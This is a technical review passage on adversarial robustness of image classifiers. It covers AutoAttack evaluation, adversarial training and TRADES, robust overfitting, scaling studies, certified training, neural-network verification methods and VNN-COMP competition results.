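Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 to give every defence the same demanding test without manual tuning. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) credits its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. Two of its four attacks are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes. One of these uses a loss based on ratios of score differences, so the loss stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by 100, as distillation in effect does. The third attack searches for the nearest decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random square patches and uses only the model's scores, so hidden gradients do not affect it.

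Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and, for all but one, measured lower accuracy than the original papers had reported. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) also notes that many models that had seemed reliable lost much of their accuracy under AutoAttack. Even small cuts to the attack affect the measured accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ran it without the boundary attack and with 40 steps instead of 100, and its accuracies were about 0.5% higher than those on the public leaderboard.

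A fixed set of attacks cannot cover every defence, and Tramèr and colleagues insist that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. *Backdoor as Probe* provides a recent example, a defence for CLIP that detects altered images and then corrects the model. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 39.6% under an attack that ignored the detector, and 27.2% when the attack also tried to avoid triggering it. Giving that second aim ten times the weight raised accuracy to 34.7%, but the attack itself had become weaker, since accuracy on the undefended model also rose, from 0.3% to 2.6%. Even the 27.2% is only an upper estimate of the defence's accuracy under the strongest attack.

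Chistyakova and Pautov try to design an attack that is guaranteed to succeed. Their method trains a substitute to copy the target model's answers near one image, attacks the substitute, and tries the resulting image on the target. If the attack fails, the method adds the target's answer to the substitute's training data, narrows the search region and repeats. They prove that this finds an adversarial example within a fixed number of rounds, under certain assumptions about the substitute. Those assumptions cannot all hold if the region contains no adversarial example for the target. The method can therefore prove that a model is vulnerable, but not that it is robust.

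Most re-examinations of defences look for a stronger attack. In November 2026, Jung and Szyller instead used the mislabelled training images described in the first section to plant weak spots, so they knew where a defence should fail and could check whether its standard scores reflected this. They audited empirical and certified defences across several datasets and network designs, and found systematic weaknesses that the standard evaluation had missed.

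## Training a model against the worst case

Researchers also use the attacks of the last section to train models. In adversarial training, a model learns from attacked inputs instead of the originals. This is robust optimisation with an approximate inner step, because an attack stands in for the exact maximum in the min-max problem. The training loop is short:

1. Take a batch of labelled training images.
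2. Attack each image using the model's current parameters $\theta$, and keep the correct label.
3. Compute the gradient of the average loss on the attacked images with respect to $\theta$.
4. Move $\theta$ a small step against that gradient, and repeat with the next batch.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues attacked each image with seven steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), each of size 2/255, inside an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. Each attack started from a new random point, so repeated passes through the data trained the model on many different versions of every image.

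The training loop resembles the robust optimisation method that finds the worst scenario for a plan, adds it to the problem and solves again. But adversarial training uses each attacked image for one update and then discards it, because the updated model will have different weaknesses.

### Danskin's theorem

The third step treats the attacked image as fixed, although a change in $\theta$ also changes which perturbation is worst. A 1967 theorem by John Danskin justifies this. Let $\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ be the worst loss for one image. If the loss is smooth in $\theta$ and a single perturbation $\delta^*$ reaches the maximum, then

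$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y).$$

The trainer can therefore find $\delta^*$, hold it fixed and differentiate as usual. The worst perturbation shifts when $\theta$ changes, but because $\delta^*$ maximises the loss, a small shift has almost no effect on the loss. For example, the loss $\theta\delta - \delta^2/2$ peaks at $\delta = \theta$, so the worst loss is $\theta^2/2$, whose slope is $\theta$. Holding $\delta$ fixed and differentiating the original loss with respect to $\theta$ gives $\delta$, which equals $\theta$ at the peak.

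Mądry and colleagues go further and state that the gradient at any exact maximiser gives a direction in which the worst loss falls. This can fail when several perturbations tie for the highest loss. Suppose a model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and its loss is $1 + 2a + b$ under one perturbation and $1 - 2a + b$ under another. At $a = b = 0$ both losses are 1. With a step size of 0.1, moving against the gradient of the first loss lowers that loss to 0.5 but raises the other to 1.3, so the worst loss rises. Moving against the average of the two gradients lowers both losses to 0.9. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a 2023 remedy of this kind, Danskin's Descent Direction, which looks for the best combination of gradients from several adversarial examples. Near-ties are plausible in real networks, since repeated PGD runs on one image end at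 many local maxima with almost equal loss.

Real networks also violate the theorem's other conditions. ReLU units make the loss non-smooth, although training almost never reaches a point where the gradient is undefined. A more serious problem is that PGD may stop at a perturbation that does not maximise the loss. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that a version of the theorem for non-smooth losses still needs at least one optimal perturbation, and that a suboptimal one can give a gradient of zero. Training then stalls even though the worst-case loss is still high.

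Mądry and colleagues reply that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller part of the perturbation set, so the update makes progress against an attacker confined to that part. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it gives up the guarantee over the whole set. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also concedes that the theorem does not strictly apply, and justifies adversarial training by its good results in practice.

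An inexact attack also means that training minimises an underestimate of the worst-case loss, because the loss at the perturbation found is never higher than the true maximum. The safe approximations used in robust optimisation overestimate the worst case instead, so their solutions keep a guarantee.

### Overfitting to the training attack

Early CIFAR-10 results show how large the underestimate can be. Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide network in three ways and measured its accuracy, in per cent, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255:

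| Training images | Unaltered test images | One-step attack | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
| One-step attack | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

The network trained on the one-step attack did better on attacked images than on unaltered ones. The attack produces such a narrow range of changes that the network can learn to use them as clues to the label. This network had no resistance to PGD. Training on PGD did make the network robust, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images by about eight points.

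The size of the network also affected the results. A narrower version, also trained on PGD, reached 79.4% on unaltered images and 43.7% under the 20-step attack. On handwritten digits, very small networks trained on PGD gave the same answer for every image, although the same networks worked with ordinary training.

One-step training is still attractive because it takes less computation, and later versions can work. The main risk is catastrophic overfitting, in which a network abruptly loses its resistance to stronger attacks during training. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a fast method with strong results avoided this in only about half of its runs. With an added safeguard, all four CIFAR-10 runs avoided it, and a small network (ResNet-18) averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Under a different strong attack it scored 50.44%,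 against 50.51% for a multi-step method. Four runs are limited evidence of reliability, since a method that fails half the time would succeed in all four about once in sixteen tries, but the accuracies show that fast training can nearly match multi-step training.

### TRADES

The objective that Mądry and colleagues minimise, $\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big]$, compares the model's answer on the attacked image with the correct label.

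Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors under attack into two parts. Natural errors are mistakes on unaltered images. Boundary errors occur on images that the model classifies correctly but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an allowed change to push them across. The researchers' method, TRADES, has a term for each:

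$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\delta\in S} D\big(p_\theta(x),\, p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the list of class probabilities that the model gives for $x$, and $D$ measures how far two such lists differ. $D$ is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in the version that *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images, and the second rewards answers that stay the same under attack, whether or not they are right.

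The loop stays mostly the same, except that the attack now looks for the perturbation that changes the model's probabilities most. It has to start slightly away from the original image, where the two lists of probabilities are identical and the gradient is therefore zero. The second term does not use the label, so a trainer can also compute it on unlabelled images.

Changing the weight $1/\lambda$ adjusts the trade-off between accuracy on unaltered images and accuracy under attack. Zhang and colleagues measured both on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031 (about 8/255). At a weight of 0.1, accuracy was 91.3% on unaltered images and 26.5% under PGD. The figures were 87.0% and 44.7% at a weight of 1, and 81.7% and 50.6% at a weight of 5.

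With a larger network and a weight of 6, TRADES reached 84.92% accuracy on unaltered images and 56.61% under 20-step PGD, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for the model of Mądry and colleagues. The 28.31-point gap between the two TRADES figures is the boundary error found by this attack. With a weight of 1, TRADES did better than that model on both measures, at 88.64% and 49.14%, so its advantage does not come only from giving up accuracy on unaltered images. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 1,000 hardly changed the results, but running one attack for more steps is a weaker check than using a variety of attacks.

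### Robust overfitting and generated data

A network can also fit its training images too closely, whatever attack it trains on. Ordinary deep networks usually tolerate long training, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that overfitting during adversarial training badly harms robust accuracy on new images. They found this effect, called robust overfitting, on four image collections, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. They tried several standard remedies, such as penalties on the parameters and altered copies of the training images, but none on its own did much better than early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network that does best on held-out images.

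Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) prove in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* that overfitting need not be harmful in principle. Under certain conditions on the data and the size of the perturbations, some large networks fit the attacked training images almost perfectly and still do well on new ones. The proof constructs such networks but does not show that training will find them. Shi, Liu and Cao also conclude that some gap between robust accuracy on training and test data is inevitable.

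More training images help narrow that gap, and generative models can produce almost any number of them. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, lists three models with the same architecture, WideResNet-70-16, on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, robust accuracy was 30.03% without extra images, 34.64% with one million generated images and 42.66% with 50 million. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from 60.86% to 75.22%. The models come from different papers with different training recipes, so the extra images may not account for the whole gain. With 50 million generated images, a smaller network of the same family reached 38.77% robust accuracy, about four points less than the larger one.

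### How far scale can go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether larger networks and more data could solve the CIFAR-10 problem. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss under attack. For generated images as good as real ones, one formula reduces to

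$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is now the number of training images, and the fit supplies the other values. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ remains however large they get.

According to the formulas, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it had seen. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more data with the same total computation, reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, about one point more than the record holder. The largest run used 300 million distinct generated images and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. It reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, and 93.68% on unaltered images.

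The same formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy would take about $10^{30}$ operations, up to a billion times as many as their best model took, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. The extrapolation is too long to give a precise figure, and it assumes today's training method and architecture, but it is still good evidence that scale alone is not a practical solution.

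To find out why accuracy would level off, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked images that their best model had got wrong. On average, they classified about 64% correctly. Assuming they would also have classified the 7,371 images that the model got right correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Using these answers and those of GPT-4, they judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of those 727, the attack had changed the image so that the model and most of the people chose the same wrong class. Without the 727 images, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

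Three raters from the research team are a small and unusual sample, and they also misread some of the unaltered originals. The attack targeted the network, so 90.46% does not measure how well people would classify images designed to fool humans. The study does show that 100% is the wrong target for this benchmark, because some images within the 8/255 ball no longer match their labels.

### The best results and their cost

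As of 2026, the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the standings have changed little since then. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The last column gives the lowest accuracy recorded under any attack, where the leaderboard lists one.

| Data, norm and radius | Model | Unaltered | AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68 | 73.71 | 73.71 |
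| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | the same with MeanSparse | 93.60 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 with MeanSparse | 95.51 | 87.28 | – |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80 | 62.12 | – |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | ViT-g (not on the leaderboard) | 83.9 | 71.0 | – |

MeanSparse, by Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), is added to a network that has already had adversarial training. It suppresses small variations of the network's internal features around their averages, which removes much of an attack's effect and little useful information. On CIFAR-10 it seemed to raise the network's score by 1.6 points. An adaptive attack then cut the score to 73.10%, below that of the original network, so RobustBench ranks the original first. MeanSparse lost a similar amount on CIFAR-100, so its AutoAttack scores in the ℓ2 and ImageNet rows, which come from *VanillaBench*,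 may also be too high.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) report the ViT-g result, which beat the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 points, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. To keep the computation manageable, they did most of the training on images 84 pixels wide and used only two or three attack steps. The network processed 5.12 billion of these small images and then about 45 million larger ones.

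Attacks slow training because each attack step requires another forward and backward pass through the network. Zhang and colleagues put the usual slowdown at more than tenfold. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a ten-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much computation. Once trained, the network runs at its normal speed.

Training a model against the worst case permanently lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* compared 184 robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate for the ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and 3.5 points less accurate for the ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The gap was 8.5 points on ImageNet at 4/255 and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 at 8/255. About half of the comparisons use a similar architecture because nobody had published a figure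 for the exact one. The averages also include models from as early as 2018, and newer models tend to lose less accuracy.

Training against the worst case gives a model strong empirical robustness inside the perturbation set used in training, but the protection can end abruptly outside it. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit-recognition network at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. It kept 89.3% accuracy under their strongest attack at that radius, but its accuracy fell sharply at slightly larger radii. Even inside the set, this training does not prove that the network is robust on any image, because both training and testing rely on attacks. A proof needs an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and some methods train networks to make such a bound small.

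## Proving that no allowed change alters the answer

To verify a network on one input is to prove that the classification margin stays positive under every allowed change to that input:

$$\min_{\delta \in S}\ \mathrm{margin}(x+\delta) > 0 .$$

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no allowed change alters the answer. It returns a proof, a counterexample or "unknown". A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof when a counterexample exists, and complete if it always finds a proof or a counterexample given enough time. Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete.

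### Exact methods and their cost

Most verifiers target networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit is on and outputs its input $z$ when $z$ is positive, and is otherwise off and outputs 0. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear function, and finding its smallest margin is a linear program. But $n$ units have up to $2^n$ combinations of states, which for 300 units is about $10^{90}$.

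Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoids listing every combination of on and off units. It extends the simplex algorithm for linear programs and treats each unit's input and output as separate variables, which may temporarily be inconsistent. The algorithm fixes inconsistencies one at a time, and considers a unit's on and off states separately only when fixes keep failing. Katz and colleagues tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 units. Individual proofs took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds for each.

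A mixed-integer program is another exact encoding. Suppose a unit's input $z$ is known to lie between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$. A variable $a$, which must be 0 or 1, records whether the unit is on, and four inequalities define its output $h$:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le u\,a, \qquad h \le z - l(1-a).$$

The constraints force $h = z$ when $a = 1$ and $h = 0$ when $a = 0$. A unit whose input cannot change sign does not need the variable $a$, so tight bounds $l$ and $u$ make the program much smaller.

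No exact method is likely to be fast on every network, because deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues proved this with a reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to variables so that every clause in a formula holds. In the reduction, each input $x_i$ ranges from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The clause "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_3$" becomes the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_1 - x_2)$, which, when its inputs are all 0 or 1, outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. Two more units for each variable compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i - 1)$, which is zero only when $x_i$ is exactly 0 or 1. An input that makes all these terms zero satisfies the formula, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve 3-SAT fast.

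The result concerns the hardest cases, and many instances can be solved in practice. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 formulas, each with up to 100 variables, encoded as networks in this way. Four tools solved all 100 formulas.

### Interval bounds

Incomplete verifiers save time by computing a lower bound on the margin instead of its exact minimum. Take a network with two inputs and two ReLU units:

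$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2 - 1.5,$$

where $x_1$ lies in $[0.8, 1.2]$ and $x_2$ in $[-0.2, 0.2]$. The inputs fill an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.2 around the point $(1, 0)$. Let $y$ be the margin, so the goal is to prove that $y$ stays positive.

Interval bound propagation passes a lower and an upper limit through the network, layer by layer. The smallest value of $x_1 - x_2$ is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$, and the largest is $1.2 + 0.2 = 1.4$. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ has the same limits. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLU units leave them unchanged, and

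$$y \ge 0.6 + 0.6 - 1.5 = -0.3 .$$

This proves nothing, because the bound is negative. The bound is also loose, because $h_1$ can equal 0.6 only when $x_2$ is 0.2, and $h_2$ only when $x_2$ is −0.2, so they cannot both equal 0.6 at once. Interval bounds ignore that both units depend on the same $x_2$, and in a deep network the resulting looseness accumulates from layer to layer. However, the method is fast, taking only about twice as much computation as running the network once.

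### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. In the example both units are always on, so $h_1 = x_1 - x_2$ and $h_2 = x_1 + x_2$. Substituting these into the output gives

$$y = (x_1 - x_2) + (x_1 + x_2) - 1.5 = 2x_1 - 1.5 \ge 0.1 .$$

The shared $x_2$ cancels, leaving the coefficients $(2, 0)$, which have an ℓ1 norm of 2. By the dual-norm identity from robust optimisation, a change of up to 0.2 can lower the margin by at most 0.4. The margin at the centre $(1,0)$ is 0.5, so it stays positive and the proof succeeds.

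A unit that can switch between on and off is not linear, so it needs a straight line below it and another above it. If its input lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, then

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l} \qquad \text{for any } \alpha \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

CROWN, a method that Huan Zhang, Tsui-Wei Weng and co-authors published in 2018, works backwards from the output. To find a lower bound on the margin, it replaces each unit with its lower line if the unit's coefficient is positive, and with its upper line if the coefficient is negative. It repeats this layer by layer until only the inputs remain.

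The slope $\alpha$ can decide whether a proof succeeds. Suppose $x_2$ now ranges from −1 to 1, so both units' inputs range from −0.2 to 2.2. The bound is $y \ge -1.5$ with $\alpha = 0$ for both units, but with $\alpha = 1$ it is $y \ge 2x_1 - 1.5 \ge 0.1$, as before. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, just as any feasible dual solution does in robust optimisation. A later version, α-CROWN, therefore searches for the best slopes by gradient ascent.

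### Branch and bound

Linear bounds can still be too loose. Suppose $y$ must never exceed 1 over the wider range for $x_2$. Its true maximum is 0.9, so the requirement holds. But the upper line for each unit is $h \le 2.2\,(z + 0.2)/2.4$, and adding the two lines gives only $y \le 1.07$, so the proof fails.

Branch and bound divides the problem into cases and computes a bound for each:

1. If the first unit is off, then $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2$ is at most 2.2, so $y \le 0.7$. This case is finished.
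2. If the first unit is on, then $h_1 = x_1 - x_2$, but the bound on $y$ is still 1.07. This case needs another split, on the second unit.
3. If the first unit is on and the second is off, $y \le 0.7$.
4. If both are on, $y = 2x_1 - 1.5 \le 0.9$.

Every final case satisfies the requirement, so the proof is complete. Splitting always settles the question eventually, because fixing the state of every unit makes the network linear within that case. The number of cases can grow exponentially, but good bounds settle most branches early. For networks with only a few inputs, verifiers often split the input ranges instead.

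The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, combines these ideas. It optimises the slopes, includes each case's defining condition in the bound calculation, and processes many cases at once on a graphics processor. For smaller networks it can pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver instead.

### A barrier for bounds on single units

Better lines would not improve the failed bound of 1.07. The upper line and the two lower lines $h \ge 0$ and $h \ge z$ enclose a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains a ReLU unit's graph over its input range. Letting the variable $a$ in the mixed-integer program take any value from 0 to 1 produces the same triangle. Solving the linear program over both triangles exactly still gives 1.07. Any convex method that describes each unit separately has this limit.

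In 2019 Hadi Salman and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice. They used more than 22 CPU-years to solve such relaxations exactly on networks that classify digits and small photographs. The exact solutions did little to close the gap between what the verifiers could prove and what attacks could break, so faster or cleverer ways of choosing lines cannot close it either.

Verifiers can get past the barrier by splitting units into cases or by describing several units together. In the example, the inequality $h_1 + h_2 \le 2.4$ holds over the whole box and proves $y \le 0.9$ without splitting. No bound on one unit alone implies this inequality. α,β-CROWN finds inequalities that involve several units, called cutting planes, and adds them during branch and bound.

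### Training for provable bounds

Adversarial training makes a network resist attacks but does not make it easy to verify. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* describes a network trained on PGD attacks for CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, that classified 72.41% of test images correctly under AutoAttack. A leading verifier, given 1,000 seconds per image, failed to prove robustness for any of the first ten images.

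Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss. With interval bounds, the trainer computes this upper bound by applying the ordinary loss function to the lowest score the intervals allow for the correct class and the highest score they allow for every other class.

Surprisingly, networks trained with loose interval bounds have consistently done better than those trained with tighter linear bounds. One reason is that the looseness depends on the network, and training can reduce it. For example, the network $y = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1.5$ computes the same function as the worked example on the original input box. It has no terms that cancel, so interval bounds prove $y \ge 0.1$ immediately. Yuhao Mao and colleagues showed that interval training moves networks towards weights for which interval bounds are tight, and that training with other bounds does not.

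The other reason is that tight bounds are harder to optimise. The original CROWN method sets the lower slope to 1 if $u$ is larger than $-l$ and to 0 otherwise, so a tiny change in the weights can make the bound jump. Nikola Jovanović and colleagues attribute the poor results of tighter bounds to such discontinuities and to the difficulty of the resulting optimisation problem.

Avoiding all cancellation restricts what a network can compute, which lowers its accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, pure interval training gave 67.49% accuracy on unaltered images and 55.99% certified accuracy. Recent methods relax the restriction by mixing the two kinds of training:

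$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{interval}},$$

where $\alpha$ is now a weight, often well below 0.1. This objective, MTL-IBP, raised the two figures to 78.82% and 64.41%. The mixture is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but that does not weaken the certificates, because a sound verifier checks the finished network separately.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* introduces AD-CERT, a method that changes the attack term. A second network, already trained against attacks, supplies the probabilities that the first network should give on attacked images. AD-CERT reached 79.21% and 65.08%. In tests on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, lowering $\alpha$ from 0.05 at first raised both clean and certified accuracy. Below a certain point, clean accuracy kept rising while certified accuracy collapsed.

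### Networks with a known sensitivity

Another approach builds the guarantee into the architecture. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if changing its input by $\epsilon$ never changes its output by more than $L\epsilon$. If this holds for every class score, the margin can fall by at most $2L\epsilon$. An image with a margin of 0.9 in a network with $L = 1$ is therefore safe against every change smaller than 0.45. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of such networks, points out that computing the certificate takes only one run of the network.

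Standard feed-forward networks without attention layers have a Lipschitz constant, but multiplying the layers' constants, the easy way to estimate it, usually gives far too large a number. In the worked example, each layer has a constant of 2 under the ℓ∞ norm, so the product is 4. The margin at the centre is 0.5, so the lower bound on the margin is $0.5 - 4 \times 0.2 = -0.3$, the same useless bound as with intervals. The true constant is 2, which gives a bound of 0.1. Designers therefore use special layers whose constants multiply to a value close to the true constant, usually 1.

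Lipschitz networks do especially well at larger radii. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), which improves ReLU networks, omits CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 from one comparison because Lipschitz methods clearly lead there. Lipschitz networks can also be very large, since certifying them needs no search. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends the approach to networks with billions of parameters.

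### The best certified accuracies

The table gives the highest certified accuracies in the 2026 papers discussed here, in per cent, beside the same network's accuracy on unaltered images.

| Data | Norm and radius | Method | Unaltered | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | ℓ∞ 0.1 | AD-CERT | 99.25 | 98.53 |
| Handwritten digits | ℓ∞ 0.3 | AD-CERT | 98.85 | 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 83.54 | 66.04 |
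| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | SortNet (Lipschitz) | 54.84 | 40.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | AD-CERT (best ReLU network) | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 108/255 | AOL (Lipschitz) | 71.6 | 49.0 |
| TinyImageNet | ℓ∞ 1/255 | MTL-IBP, wide network | 41.89 | 28.35 |

The MTL-IBP rows come from Ladner and colleagues, the ℓ2 row from *LipNeXt*, and the remaining rows from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. *LipNeXt*'s own networks do better than AOL at smaller ℓ2 radii.

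At the larger radius, certified networks are much less accurate than the best network in the last section. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, that network had 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on unaltered images. The best certified network has 40.39% certified accuracy and 54.84% accuracy on unaltered images. But for networks trained to be verifiable, attacks and proofs give nearly the same figure. The AD-CERT network at 8/255 has 36.69% accuracy under AutoAttack and 35.84% certified accuracy, so its true robust accuracy is known to within one percentage point.

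Some of the remaining gap is due to limited computing time. Ladner and colleagues describe a wider version of the 2/255 network. Its certified accuracy is 60.28%, compared with 66.04% for the narrower one, but the verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of the wide network's images and 6.58% of the narrow one's. If all the unresolved images were robust, the figures would be 74.61% and 72.62%, so the wide network may be the more robust of the two. Across six networks and 60,000 images, 2,994 attempts reached the 1,000-second limit without an answer, using nearly 35 days of computing time in total.

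### The verification competition

Since 2020 researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Each problem consists of a network, a requirement and a time limit. A tool gains 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer and scores zero if it runs out of time. The organisers rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, then add up each tool's scores across the benchmarks.

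In 2025 eight teams entered and one withdrew. The regular track had 16 benchmarks, each of which needed votes from at least half the participants, and an extended track had nine. In 2026 eleven teams entered 13 tools, with 24 regular benchmarks and six extended ones. The table shows regular-track results for the eight highest-ranked tools of 2026 and the two others that also competed in 2025.

| Tool | Score 2025 (of 1,600) | Solved 2025 | Wrong 2025 | Score 2026 (of 2,400) | Solved 2026 | Wrong 2026 |
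|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 0 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | – | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 0 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 5 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 0 | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 2 | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| Bright | – | – | – | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| n2v | – | – | – | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
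| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 0 | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 55 | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved about 95% of the 2,699 regular problems in 2025 and 94% of 3,373 in 2026. These shares depend heavily on which problems people submit. In both years, 1,080 of the problems were about sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them. Without them, its 2026 share is 91%. It solved 38 of 60 problems that were chosen to be hard and came from the networks with certified training described above.

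Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, had no recorded wrong answers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Another newcomer, SuperSimple, ran an attack and then linear bounds, without branch and bound. These simple methods solved 1,551 problems, or 46%, and much of the rest depends on splitting.

The largest network in the competition is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 VGG16 problems in both years, but some of them allow only a single pixel to change, so this result does not show that verifiers can handle ordinary perturbation sets at that size. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks, where every pixel may change, have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. Architecture also affects how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers in the competition have at most 76,000 parameters,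 yet α,β-CROWN solved only 61.5% of their problems in 2026, because attention layers contain products and other functions that are harder to bound than ReLU units.

### When a reported proof is wrong

The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. They mark a claimed proof as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, so an unsound verifier can score well on problems where counterexamples are hard to find. In 2026 the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while the next best tool reported 123. The benchmark's designers had removed images on which a strong attack succeeded. They warned, as Kaulen and colleagues report, that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT's score is not evidence that its claimed proofs are correct, though they may be.

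Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) report in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* that the verifier Marabou had already given unsound results on the same benchmark. Marabou passed the problems to a commercial solver, which could report that no counterexample existed in cases where researchers expected one.

To test for such errors directly, the α,β-CROWN team built SoundnessBench, a set of problems with planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss. In 2025, all 50 problems had a planted counterexample. α,β-CROWN found all 50, while CORA claimed proofs for 18 of the problems and NeuralSAT for 12. The main scoring still gave those proofs full credit because of a rounding problem.

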